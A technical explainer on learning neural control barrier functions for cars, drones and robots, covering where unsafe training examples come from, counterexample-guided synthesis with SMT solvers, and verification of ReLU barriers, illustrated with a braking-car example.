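# Sampling unsafe regions when learning neural control barrier functions from data

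## What a control barrier function is and why it needs examples of unsafe states

A control barrier function (CBF) assigns a number to every state of a controlled machine, such as a car, a drone or a robot arm. The number is zero or positive for a set of states that the machine can always stay in using the controls available to it, and negative for the states it must avoid. A small program running alongside the ordinary controller uses the function to correct commands that would take the machine out of that set. Engineers have used CBFs for cruise control, lane keeping, quadrotors, walking robots and teams of robots.

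An engineer can write a control barrier function by hand for a simple machine, but this is hard for a complicated one. Exact numerical methods require too much computation as the number of state variables grows, and *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) puts the practical limit of grid-based solvers at around five variables. Researchers have therefore turned to training neural networks on sampled states. Training needs examples of both safe and unsafe states, but a machine that works properly almost never visits the unsafe ones. Researchers disagree about where to get these examples, and the choice largely determines what anyone can claim about the trained function.

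### The function and the filter

Write $x$ for the state (positions, speeds, angles) and $u$ for the control (braking, steering, thrust). Most of the theory concerns control-affine systems,

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u,$$

in which $f$ describes how the state moves when the control is zero and $g$ how strongly the control pushes it. The control enters linearly, which later makes the correction cheap to compute. It is a real restriction, though. Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, point out that a vehicle with saturating tyre forces, a limit on steering rate and motor lag does not fit this form.

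Safety here means forward invariance: every trajectory that starts inside a given set stays inside it. In the 1940s Nagumo showed that, for a system with no control input and a smooth function $h$ whose gradient does not vanish on the edge, the set where $h \ge 0$ is forward invariant exactly when $h$ is not decreasing anywhere on that edge. Barrier certificates, which date from the 2000s, apply the same idea to systems whose controller is already fixed. A CBF leaves the control open. In the definition that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give, a continuously differentiable $h$ is a CBF if, at every state in its domain,

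$$\sup_{u \in U} \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

$U$ is the set of controls the machine can produce, so the left side is the highest rate of change of $h$ that any of them can achieve. The function $\alpha$ is increasing, with $\alpha(0) = 0$; a common choice is $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ with $\gamma > 0$. This inequality is called the derivative condition. It allows $h$ to fall quickly well inside the set, only slowly near the boundary (where $h = 0$), and not at all on the boundary. With $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, $h$ can shrink no faster than $e^{-\gamma t}$, so a trajectory that starts with $h$ above zero never reaches zero.

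Ames and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth controller obeying the condition keeps the system in the set, again provided the gradient of $h$ does not vanish on the boundary. They also prove a converse: if some controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded set of this kind, then the function that defines the set is a CBF on it. So the condition is no stricter than it needs to be. (Sign conventions vary. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a survey of the field, make $h$ negative on the safe side, as do So and colleagues. Here non-negative always means safe.)

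The correcting program is the safety filter. Given a command $u_{\text{ref}}$ from any controller, it solves

$$\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{ref}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

which picks the nearest allowed control that satisfies the derivative condition. The constraint is linear in $u$, so if the limits on $u$ are linear too, this is a quadratic program, and Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, put the solving rate at around a thousand times a second. The formulation has been stable for years; *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) still uses it almost unchanged. The program can fail, however. As Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note, it may have no solution when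 the safety constraint conflicts with the actuator limits. For a single constraint and a genuine CBF that cannot happen inside the set, because the definition already accounts for $U$. For a function that merely resembles a CBF it can.

### A car that has hit nothing and is already lost

Suppose a car is $d$ metres from a wall, is driving straight at it at $v$ metres per second, and can brake at up to 5 m/s². The specification forbids only reaching the wall while still moving. The states in which the car does this form the failure set.

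Stopping from speed $v$ takes $v^2/(2 \cdot 5) = v^2/10$ metres. At $d = 10$ and $v = 12$, the car has not hit anything, but it needs 14.4 m to stop and has only 10 m. Even under full braking, it crashes at about 6.6 m/s. This state is outside the failure set but inside the unsafe set, which contains the failure set and every state from which no allowed control can keep the system out of the failure set. Control theorists call the unsafe set the backward reachable set of the failure set, and Yang (2025), in *Training Safety Control Filters Using High-dimensional and Un-labeled Data*, calls it "the true dynamics-dependent unsafe set". Many papers, however, use "unsafe set" for the failure set alone.

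The function $h = d - v^2/10$ separates the two sides correctly. To check the derivative condition, let $u$ be the braking, between 0 and 5. Distance changes at rate $-v$ and speed at rate $-u$, so

$$\dot{h} = -v + \frac{v\,u}{5}.$$

Full braking, $u = 5$, gives $\dot h = 0$. This satisfies the derivative condition wherever $h \ge 0$, because the right side, $-\alpha(h)$, is zero or negative there. The form of the function comes from Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), who used it in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* to keep a car in its lane. Their function is the distance left before the lane edge, minus the squared sideways speed divided by twice the largest allowed acceleration.

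Taking $\alpha(h) = h$, the filter's constraint becomes $u \ge 5(1 - h/v)$. At 12 m/s it works out as follows.

| Distance to wall (m) | $h$ | Least braking that satisfies the constraint (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25.6 | none |
| 20 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| 14.4 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | −4.4 | 6.8, more than the brakes can supply |

In the last row, the quadratic program correctly has no solution, because no control would save the car. The condition therefore fails outside the safe set in this example. Castañeda and colleagues note that this does not affect the set's invariance, because the condition needs to hold only on the set itself.

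Distance alone, $h = d$, gives the filter nothing to adjust, because $\dot h = -v$ whatever the brakes do. With a fixed time gap, $\dot h$ does depend on braking. Ames and colleagues started their 2016 cruise-control example from $h = d - 1.8v$, a rule of thumb for following distance, but in simulation the resulting controller exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration, and they derived a second function that takes the force limits into account. Against the wall, with 5 m/s² of braking, the 1.8-second rule leaves enough room to stop only up to 18 m/s. At 25 m/s it accepts a gap of 45 m when the car needs 62.5 m. For a nearly identical system, a point mass with bounded acceleration, So and colleagues likewise find that, among the barriers in their family that are linear in position and speed, the only valid one forbids any movement towards the obstacle.

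The states to keep the machine in are usually a strict subset of the states the specification permits. *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) states that making the whole permitted set invariant is generally impossible, so the designer has to choose a subset. Ames and colleagues give one method, which is to fix an evasive manoeuvre, follow it from state $x$, and let $h(x)$ be the smallest safety margin along the way. For the car, with full braking as the manoeuvre and distance as the margin, this gives exactly $d - v^2/10$. Most machines have no known formula of this kind, and computing the smallest margin and its gradient at every state gets harder as the number of state variables rises.

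### The training loss

A neural CBF replaces the formula with a network $h_\theta$, and training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make a loss small. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use a typical three-part loss. With $[z]_+$ for the larger of $z$ and zero, it is

$$
\begin{aligned}
L(\theta) ={}& w_s \sum_{x\ \text{safe}} [\varepsilon_s - h_\theta(x)]_+ \;+\; w_u \sum_{x\ \text{unsafe}} [\varepsilon_u + h_\theta(x)]_+ \\
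&+\; w_d \sum_{(x,u)} \big[\varepsilon_d - \nabla h_\theta(x)\cdot(f(x)+g(x)u) - \alpha h_\theta(x)\big]_+ .
\end{aligned}
$$

Each part is a hinge: zero once its condition holds with some margin $\varepsilon$ to spare, and growing in proportion to the shortfall otherwise.

The safe term penalises the network for every safe example on which $h_\theta$ is below $\varepsilon_s$. With a margin of 0.1, a safe point where $h_\theta$ is 0.03 incurs a penalty of 0.07, and one where it is 5 incurs none. The unsafe term penalises the network for every unsafe example on which $h_\theta$ is above $-\varepsilon_u$. The last term penalises failures of the derivative condition. Yang and Sibai evaluate this condition on pairs of a safe state and the control applied there, keeping only pairs that lead to another safe state. Castañeda and colleagues likewise use every state and control in their demonstrations,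 because that makes the set of controls the filter later permits as large as the data allows. Other versions use the action of one chosen policy. The weights $w$ set the relative importance of the three terms, each of which is a sum over finitely many points.

Without unsafe examples, $h_\theta$ can have zero loss even if it equals the same positive constant $c$ everywhere. The safe term is zero once $c$ reaches $\varepsilon_s$. The gradient of a constant is zero, so the derivative term is zero once $\alpha c$ reaches $\varepsilon_d$. This function gives the doomed car at 10 m the same value as a parked one. The filter's constraint reduces to $0 \ge -\alpha c$, which every command satisfies, so the filter never intervenes. Training may not produce exactly this function, but no term in the loss pushes $h_\theta$ below zero anywhere.

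Leaving out the safe examples causes the opposite problem. So and colleagues construct a function that satisfies the unsafe and derivative terms perfectly even though its safe set is empty. This is why training usually includes both kinds of example. They also show that the result then depends heavily on the labels. If the set of states labelled safe is larger than the set in which the controls can keep the system, no function satisfies all the terms at once. In their example, the trained boundary ends up outside the true one, and the derivative condition fails there. If the labelled set is too small, training can succeed and produce a valid function, but its safe set is smaller than it needs to be.

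Examples from the failure set alone rule out the constant function, but they do not determine where the boundary goes. Labeling a crash at $d = 0$ as unsafe does not label the car's state at 10 m, and if the derivative term covers only safe data, no term in the loss applies to that state. Vamsi and colleagues complain that labels across the literature are geometric, so networks learn a smoothed outline of the obstacles. This is a fair warning about what happens by default, but it is too sweeping as a description of the whole field, since both So and colleagues and Yang and Sibai aim at the larger, dynamics-dependent set. The error from geometric labels grows with speed. The car's unsafe states reach 2.5 m from the wall at 5 m/s and 90 m at 30 m/s.

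### Why examples near the boundary are scarce

Competent controllers keep away from the boundary of the safe set. For example, a driver who always brakes at 2 m/s² and stops just at the wall starts braking 36 m out when travelling at 12 m/s. From then on, $h = 0.15v^2$, which is 21.6 at the start and drops below 1 only when the car slows to about 2.6 m/s. Recordings of this driver constrain the boundary tightly at 2 m/s. At 12 m/s, a network has to place it somewhere in the 36 m between the wall and the nearest safe example, with no data to show that the correct distance is 14.4 m from the wall.

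Collecting failures on purpose is also expensive. Castañeda and colleagues note that reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error, often involves abundant failures during training, which is hard to justify with real cars. Even a recorded crash is difficult to label. If a driver at 12 m/s never brakes and hits the wall, the log includes a state at $d = 30$ that was safe because the driver could still have stopped in time. A state is unsafe only if no control the machine could have used would have prevented the failure, but a recording shows only the control it did use. In some tasks the failure set itself is hard to write down; Yang and Sibai give tailgating as an example.

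Monitoring data from other engineered systems also contains few unsafe examples. *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring* (2026) deals with predicting unsafe behaviour from telemetry, not with CBFs. In one of its test sets, only 22 of 164 windows are unsafe, which limits the precision of its results. It also treats labels near the boundary as noisy. This is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that labels are least reliable for the examples that matter most.

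Uniform sampling also places few points near the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Among all states of the car with $d$ up to 100 m and $v$ up to 30 m/s, about 30% are unsafe, but only about 2% lie within a metre of the boundary, so a thousand random samples would include roughly 19 such states. Covering the boundary takes far more points as state variables are added. At ten points per axis, the car's boundary takes about ten points, while that of a six-variable racing car, the kind of model Vamsi and colleagues use, takes about 100,000.

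### Two ways to be wrong, and five places to look

A false-safe error is an unsafe state classified as safe. The filter then lets the machine enter a state from which it cannot recover, and by the time the problem shows up in $h$ or its constraint, there may be no control left that can prevent an accident.

A false-unsafe error labels a safe state as unsafe. Usually this makes the filter more restrictive than it needs to be. A filter that copied the gentle driver's limits would rule out every distance between 14.4 and 36 m at 12 m/s, and in a tight space a robot might never finish its task. But these errors can also make a valid certificate impossible. Suppose someone cautiously marks everything within 20 m of the wall as unsafe. A car 25 m from the wall at 12 m/s is still labelled safe, yet it cannot stop before the 20 m line, so the remaining set is not forward invariant and no CBF exists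 for it. Extra caution in the labels helps only if the controls can keep the system inside the smaller safe set.

There are roughly five approaches to finding unsafe examples, and the review of the field in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) makes some of the same distinctions. The first, for cases where someone can specify the unsafe set, is to sample it directly and use a verifier to find the points that training missed. A verifier either proves the barrier conditions over a whole region or reports where they may fail. The second is to give up the proof and search along the learned boundary for states that break the derivative condition. The third is to simulate the system forward from a state and label that state by what happens. Vamsi and colleagues do this by trying emergency manoeuvres in a learned model. The fourth, used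 by Robey, Hu and colleagues in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2020), is to start from safe demonstrations alone and label a thin layer of points around the demonstrated region as unsafe. The fifth, from Castañeda and colleagues, is to train the function to be negative on states unlike any in the demonstrations, whether or not anything bad would happen there.

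## The unsafe set is known: sample it and let a solver find the missed points

If an engineer can write the failure set as a formula, a computer can draw as many unsafe examples from it as training needs, without any real crashes. For the braking car, the set is every state with $d \le 0$ and $v > 0$. Researchers in formal synthesis, who want a function and a proof that it is correct, start from such a formula. They do not need to label the states that have not failed yet but can no longer avoid failure.

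To see why, fix the controller, so that the system is $\dot x = f(x)$. Write $X_0$ for the states it may start in and $X_F$ for the failure set. A barrier certificate has to satisfy three conditions:

$$h \ge 0 \text{ on } X_0, \qquad h < 0 \text{ on } X_F, \qquad \dot h > 0 \text{ wherever } h = 0.$$

Suppose $h$ is zero or positive at a state that leads to failure. By the time the system reaches $X_F$, $h$ must have dropped below zero, so at some moment it is zero and not rising, which the third condition forbids. A function that meets all three conditions is therefore negative at every state from which this controller fails, including states that appear in no dataset. The same reasoning applies to a CBF, with the best available control in place of the fixed controller. It is still hard to make the conditions hold at every state when training uses only finitely many.

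### Grids over the stated regions

Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, train two small networks together, a controller with 5 hidden neurons and a barrier certificate with 10. Their running example is a car that drives at constant speed and steers to follow a line. The car's state is its distance from the line and its heading error. The car fails if it strays more than 5 units from the line or points more than 90° away from it, and the domain extends to 6 units and 126°.

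The program generates training data by laying a mesh over the box around each region (domain, starting states, failure set) and discarding the points outside the region. For the car, the mesh over the domain has $2^8 \times 2^8 = 65{,}536$ points. The failure set covers about 40% of the domain's area, so a mesh of this size gives about 26,000 unsafe examples without any simulated runs.

The boundary is harder to sample, because the third condition applies only where $h = 0$ and a grid point almost never lands exactly there. Zhao and colleagues therefore apply the derivative term to every grid point in a narrow belt around the boundary, which for the car is $|h| \le 0.01$. They also add small tolerances to each term, so that points between the samples are more likely to satisfy the conditions too.

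Once the training loss reaches zero, a solver called iSAT3 checks the conditions over the whole domain. The car's first pair of networks, trained with zero tolerances, failed this check. Raising the tolerance on the derivative term to 0.01 and retraining produced a pair that passed. The first function may still have been correct, because iSAT3 used piecewise-linear approximations of the network, and the tolerances partly compensate for the approximation error. After a failed check, the method only increases the tolerances and retrains, without adding the point where the check failed to the training set.

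Checking took 5 to 15 seconds on three systems with two state variables, and 22 minutes and 101 minutes on two systems with three. At the same 256 points per axis, a grid for six variables would have about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ points.

### Failure sets known only from sensor points

A robot in an unfamiliar room can measure where the obstacles are, even though it has no formula for them. *Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions Using a Supervised Machine Learning Approach* (Srinivasan, Dabholkar and colleagues, 2020) takes unsafe examples from LiDAR, a scanner that sends out laser beams and measures how far each one travels. Every point where a beam hits something becomes an unsafe example, and a point a fixed distance back along the same beam becomes a safe one.

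They then fit a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two labelled sets with as wide a margin as it can. The penalty is infinite for misclassifying an unsafe point and finite for a safe one, so the fitted function is negative at every measured obstacle point but also classifies some free space as unsafe.

That statement covers only the measured points. To guarantee safety, Srinivasan and colleagues assume that a mapping robot has already toured the room and collected points dense enough to cover every obstacle's edge. The region where the learned function is negative should then contain all the obstacles, and they prove that if it does, the filter keeps the robot outside that region. They argue only informally that the region contains the obstacles, saying this should hold as the angle between beams shrinks to zero. Scanners come close to this at short range. With 0.08° between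 beams, neighbouring hits on a surface 10 m away and facing the scanner are about 1.4 cm apart.

When the robot collects points as it moves, Srinivasan and colleagues claim safety only within sensor range. The robot has not seen the far sides of the obstacles or anything beyond its range, so the learned function may be positive there. The invariance theorem also applies only to a fixed function, whereas the online version fits a new one at every step, so the theorem does not rule out a state being positive under one fit and negative under the next.

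In simulations from ten starting points in a 3.2 by 2 workspace with five obstacles, the offline version's paths had an average correlation of 0.99 with the paths under the true barrier function. The online version averaged 0.92, with a worst case of 0.76. These correlations measure how similar the paths are, not how safe they are. The simulated robot obeys $\dot x = u$ with no limit on $u$, so it can stop instantly. Its failure set and unsafe set are therefore the same, and labelling only the obstacles as unsafe is correct, though it would be wrong for the braking car.

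### The counterexample loop

Most points in a grid fall where the function is already right. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020) starts from a few hundred random points and uses a solver to find the rest. This method is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). The solver is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist.

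*A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) gives a small example of what such a solver can do. The question is whether the function $\tanh(2-2x) - 3\tanh(1-x) + \tfrac32$, which is a tiny neural network, is negative for any $x \ge 0$. Evaluating it at a million points would not settle this. An SMT solver that handles $\tanh$ returns "unsat", meaning that the formula has no solution, which proves that the function is never negative for $x \ge 0$.

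One pass through the loop of Peruffo and colleagues goes as follows.

1. Draw 500 or 1,000 random points and train a network on them with a loss of the kind described earlier.
2. Write the trained network out as an explicit formula. Most of their networks use polynomial activations, so the result is a polynomial.
3. Negate the barrier conditions and ask the solver for a state that satisfies the negation. In the sign convention used here, the query is

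$$(x \in X_0 \wedge h(x) < 0)\ \vee\ (x \in X_F \wedge h(x) \ge 0)\ \vee\ (h(x) = 0 \wedge \dot h(x) < 0),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or".

4. If the solver answers "unsat", stop. No state breaks any condition, so $h$ is a barrier certificate.
5. Otherwise the solver returns a counterexample. Scatter a cloud of random points around it, move them in the direction that makes the violation worse, add them to the data for the condition that failed, and retrain.

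The third part of the query takes the solver longest because it contains a high-order expression and applies only on a thin surface. The program therefore checks the other two parts first and moves on to the third only when neither has a counterexample. If the solver runs out of time on the third part, it tries an easier version that replaces $h = 0$ with $|h| < 0.05$.

Peruffo and colleagues also had trouble with the belt in training. A candidate with no samples in its belt has no derivative loss, and they found that training tended to produce such candidates whatever width they gave the belt. They changed the loss to reward samples that lie in the belt and satisfy the derivative condition.

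The third part is also slightly too lenient, since it allows $\dot h = 0$. Consider a point that drifts right at speed 1, with failure at $x > 0$. The function $h = -x^3$ has $\dot h = -3x^2$, which is zero at the boundary, so the query returns no counterexample even though the point moves into the failure set. Nagumo's theorem excludes this case because the gradient of $h$ vanishes at the boundary. Zhao et al. and Edwards et al. avoid it by requiring $\dot h$ to be strictly positive on the boundary.

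### False alarms without false proofs

Peruffo and colleagues use two solvers, Z3 and dReal. Z3's answers are exact whether or not it finds a solution, but it handles only polynomials. dReal also handles exponentials and trigonometric functions. If dReal returns "unsat", the formula has no solution. If it returns a state, that state is only guaranteed to satisfy the formula with every inequality relaxed by a small amount $\delta$, here $10^{-6}$.

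The asymmetry cannot lead the solver to certify a bad function. Any true counterexample also solves the relaxed formula, so if the relaxed formula has no solutions, there are no true counterexamples. A state can solve the relaxed formula without breaking any condition, but such a spurious counterexample just becomes one more training point and may require an extra round.

dReal's tolerance can keep a good function from being certified. With full braking, the correct function for the car, $h = d - v^2/10$, has $\dot h$ exactly zero on its whole boundary. The query is for boundary states with $\dot h < 0$, but dReal may accept $\dot h$ up to $10^{-6}$, so any boundary state could be reported as a false counterexample. Designing for slightly weaker brakes than the car has adds a margin. With $h = d - v^2/9.8$ and the real 5 m/s², $\dot h$ is about $0.02v$, well above the tolerance unless the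 car has almost stopped.

### Benchmarks and what they cover

Peruffo and colleagues report eight systems, all run on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The times are totals over all rounds.

| System | State variables | Initial samples | Training (s) | Checking (s) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 500 | 27.2 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Exponential | 2 | 500 | 13.9 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Polynomial | 2 | 1,000 | 64.3 | 0.02 | 2 |
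| Hybrid (two sets of dynamics) | 2 | 500 | 9.0 | 15.5 | 8 |
| Obstacle avoidance | 3 | 500 | 19.6 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Linear, fourth order | 4 | 1,000 | 76.8 | 0.17 | 2 |
| Linear, sixth order | 6 | 1,000 | 74.9 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Linear, eighth order | 8 | 1,000 | 95.8 | 74.6 | 2 |

On obstacle avoidance, an earlier method that samples the domain uniformly and checks once at the end used about 2.1 million points and 53 minutes of training. The loop used 500 points and 20 seconds. The first candidate passed on both this problem and the Darboux system, so the saving there came from needing far fewer points than the grid supplied, not from counterexamples. The hybrid system was the one that relied on the loop, taking eight rounds in the reported run and between one and ten over 100 repeats.

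The eight-variable result is weaker than it looks because both the dynamics and the learned function are linear. The network has two hidden nodes with activations of order one, so the boundary it learns is a flat plane through the state space. In the six- and eight-variable problems, the failure set as printed also lies entirely outside the stated domain. The times show that a solver can check a plane against linear dynamics in eight dimensions, but they are little evidence that it could check a curved boundary. Researchers later built verifiers specifically for larger networks.

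The comparison with older numerical methods is better evidence for using the solver. Peruffo and colleagues also ran SOSTOOLS, which searches for polynomial certificates by convex optimisation, and it produced candidates for five of the eight systems. All five would have counted as successes without the check by Z3. Z3 confirmed one, found a counterexample to another, and ran out of time on the other three because the coefficients had very different sizes and many decimal places.

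Fossil, now in its second version (Fossil 2.0), is a software tool that automates this kind of loop. Edwards and colleagues built on Fossil and extended the loop to learn a controller alongside the certificate. Their framework also covers goals other than safety, such as reaching a target region while avoiding the failure set.

### One round with the braking car

The first candidate is the distance to the wall, $h = d$, with $\alpha(h) = h$. It passes the check on the failure set, leaving aside the edge case $d = 0$. As before, $\dot h = -v$, so the derivative condition is $-v \ge -d$, or $v \le d$. For a CBF, the solver has to look for a state with $h \ge 0$ at which every allowed braking force violates the condition. The braking force does not appear in this condition, so the solver needs only a state with $d \ge 0$ and $v > d$.

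Two of the states it might return are $(d, v) = (10, 12)$ and $(2, 3)$.

| State | $\dot h$ | Lowest value allowed | Stopping distance (m) | Can the car stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m, 12 m/s | −12 | −10 | 14.4 | no |
| 2 m, 3 m/s | −3 | −2 | 0.9 | yes, with 1.1 m to spare |

Both states break the derivative condition, but only the one at 10 m is unsafe. A counterexample shows that the candidate is wrong at a state, but not whether $h$ should be negative there or should keep its sign and change its slope. The correct function is −4.4 at 10 m, so the condition no longer applies there, and 1.1 at 2 m, where full braking now satisfies the condition.

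This is why the loop adds the point to the data for the derivative condition without a safety label. A program that marked every counterexample as unsafe would make a false-unsafe error at 2 m. In the region with $d$ up to 100 m and $v$ up to 30 m/s, only about 4% of the states that break the condition are safe, but they are all at speeds below 10 m/s, where a parking car has to operate.

The opposite mismatch is far more common, with more than half of the car's unsafe states satisfying the condition under this candidate. At 40 m and 25 m/s, the car needs 62.5 m to stop, so it cannot stop in time, yet it satisfies the condition because $-25 \ge -40$. A solver searching for violations will not return this state, but it can still find the violation that follows, since even under full braking $v$ exceeds $d$ once $d$ falls below about 21 m. A proof that no state violates the condition therefore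 also rules out states that lead to violations. However, collecting counterexamples cannot produce a set of correctly labelled unsafe examples.

Suppose retraining now gives $h = d - v$, which is negative at both returned states. On its boundary at 12 m and 12 m/s, full braking gives $\dot h = -12 + 5 = -7$, but the condition requires $\dot h \geq 0$. The solver can return this state, and the loop continues.

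### Why the loop may never end

A finished run comes with a proof, but a run is not generally guaranteed to finish. Peruffo and colleagues note that, because the domain is continuous, the solver can always have another point to return. Sometimes no valid function exists. For example, if the starting set includes the car at 10 m and 12 m/s, the loop will produce counterexamples until somebody stops it, with no indication that the specification is impossible. In other cases, a certificate exists, but the chosen network is too small to represent it.

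The loop can also get stuck on a function that is already correct. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) analyses this problem for contraction metrics, which are distance measures under which neighbouring trajectories move closer together. As with a barrier function, a learner has to make an inequality, $q(x) \le 0$, hold at every state $x$.

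The verifier evaluates $q$ on a grid in which no state is further than $\tau$ from a grid point. If $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for $q$, then $q$ can exceed its value at the nearest grid point by at most $L\tau$, so the verifier accepts only if $q \le -L\tau$ at every grid point. The learner uses a hinge loss that is zero once $q \le -\varepsilon$ at every training point. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $L\tau$, and training has reached $q \le -\varepsilon$ everywhere, but $q \le -L\tau$ still fails at some grid points. The metric is valid, but the verifier rejects it and returns those grid points. The loss and its gradient are already zero there, so retraining changes nothing and the verifier rejects the same metric again.

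In Preciado's experiments, with two state variables, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a grid of $121^2$ points, this happened in 19 of 20 runs within the limit of 12 retraining rounds. With $\varepsilon$ set above whatever margin the verifier required, all 20 runs on the same grid diverged. The computed Lipschitz constant kept growing during retraining, in the worst run by a factor of nearly ten million, and the required margin grew with it. On a finer grid of $2001^2$ points, 19 of 20 runs were certified after a median of two retraining rounds. Further comparisons on this grid showed no benefit from tying $\varepsilon$ to the verifier's margin, so the improvement probably came mostly from the finer grid, which has about 270 times as many points to check.

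Training can stall this way whenever the loss reaches zero but the verifier checks a stricter condition, whether or not the inequality is about contraction. It can happen with a barrier function checked by dReal, where $\delta$ plays the role of $L\tau$. If training stops at the exact function for the braking car, dReal can return boundary states indefinitely, and none of them will change the network.

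Some variants of the loop have termination guarantees. Preciado proves termination for a fixed grid, provided that some metric in the family meets the margin everywhere, that the margin is large enough for every metric in the family, and that each round of training satisfies the inequality at all points collected so far. Each rejection then adds a new grid point, so the loop must end by the time every point has been added. For the $2001^2$ grid this could take about four million rounds, and ordinary gradient training is not guaranteed to satisfy the inequality at every collected point. A 2025 variant by Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga also has termination guarantees and works on black-box systems without an SMT solver, but it certifies stability rather than barrier conditions.

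### A proof from one recorded trajectory

All of this requires equations for the system, because the solver has to compute $\dot h$ at unvisited states. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes part of that requirement. It works in discrete time and writes the next state as $x^+ = A\,D(x)$, where $D(x)$ is a list of candidate terms, such as $x_1$, $e^{-x_1}$ and $\sin^2 x_1$, and $A$ is an unknown coefficient matrix.

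Each recorded step gives one linear equation per state variable for the entries of $A$. If there are at least as many steps as candidate terms, and the steps are varied enough, the equations determine $A$ exactly. For a system with two state variables and six candidate terms, a single trajectory of length 7 is enough. The loop then runs as before, using the recovered model in the solver's query.

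They also relax the barrier conditions. Under an ordinary discrete-time certificate, $h$ may not fall at any step. Under a $k$-inductive one, $h$ may fall by up to $\epsilon$ in a single step, as long as it is at or above its starting value after $k$ steps. To leave room for the dip, $h$ must be below $-(k-1)\epsilon$ on the failure set. For example, with $k = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, if a trajectory starts at $h = 0$, then $h$ may dip to −0.1 but must return to at least 0 on the next step, and $h$ must be below −0.1 at every failure state.

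Wooding and colleagues verify certificates for three systems, each with two state variables. On the one with six candidate terms, dReal rejected the candidate trained on 1,000 points. They added 20 points near the counterexample, and the retrained function passed. They then tested each certificate against the ordinary conditions, and all three failed. These functions therefore needed the relaxation, but an ordinary certificate might still exist for the same systems. They also observed in various simulations that $k$-inductive certificates generally took fewer rounds of the loop than ordinary ones.

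Of the formal methods, this one needs the least data from unsafe states. The recorded trajectory need not go near the failure set, because the list of terms, $D(x)$, extends the model to states the system has never visited. The proof therefore depends heavily on $D(x)$, which it assumes contains every term in the true dynamics. It also assumes that the measurements have no noise and that the recorded values of the terms are linearly independent. Wooding and colleagues mention extensions to noisy data and to omitted terms with known bounds, but the three certificates use neither.

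A missing term can be hard to notice. If there are exactly as many recorded steps as terms, the equations have an exact solution even when the list of terms is wrong, so the model reproduces the recording perfectly. If a car's brakes fade at high speed but the recording covers only gentle driving, a model without a term for fading could fit every measurement. The solver's safety proof would then be correct for the model, but it may not hold for the real car, whose brakes are weaker at high speed.

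## Proving larger networks correct and retraining on whole regions

SMT solvers slow down sharply as the network grows. On Darboux, the two-variable benchmark from the earlier experiments, the SMT solver dReal checked a barrier network with 32 neurons in 1.3 seconds but had not finished one with 64 neurons after three hours. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) reports these timings and presents a method that took two seconds for 64 neurons and under two minutes for 1,024. The method is faster because it uses the piecewise-linear structure of ReLU networks.

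### Flat pieces and the corners between them

A ReLU neuron outputs $[z]_+$, which equals its input $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network is an affine function, $h = w\cdot x + r$. The state space therefore splits into polytopes, called activation regions, and the gradient $w$ is constant on each one.

A ReLU barrier for the braking car could be

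$$h(d,v) = d - 2v - 2[v-10]_+ - 2[v-20]_+ .$$

For speeds up to 30 m/s, the car's barrier function $h$ has three regions, and its boundary is three straight segments. Forward invariance depends only on behavior at the boundary, so a verifier can ignore every region that the boundary does not cross. In each remaining region, it searches for a boundary state at which every allowed control makes $\dot h = w\cdot(f+gu)$ negative. In the car's middle region, $w = (1,-4)$ and full braking gives $\dot h = 20 - v$, which is never negative there because the region ends at 20 m/s. The verifier also checks that no failure state has $h \ge 0$.

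If the controls have no limits and $g$ is a constant matrix, any region where $w\cdot g$ is not zero passes without a search, because a large enough control can always push $h$ upwards.

A function can fail to be a CBF even when its flat pieces lie close to the true boundary. Suppose the middle segment instead joins two points on the car's true stopping curve, 10 m at 10 m/s and 40 m at 20 m/s. The car can stop from every state above this segment, but full braking now gives $\dot h = 15 - v$, which is negative above 15 m/s. A car that starts on the boundary at 34 m and 18 m/s and brakes fully reaches 15 m/s with 24.1 m left, less than the 25 m needed to stay in the set. The car does not crash, but it has left the set, so the function is not a CBF even though the set contains no unsafe states.

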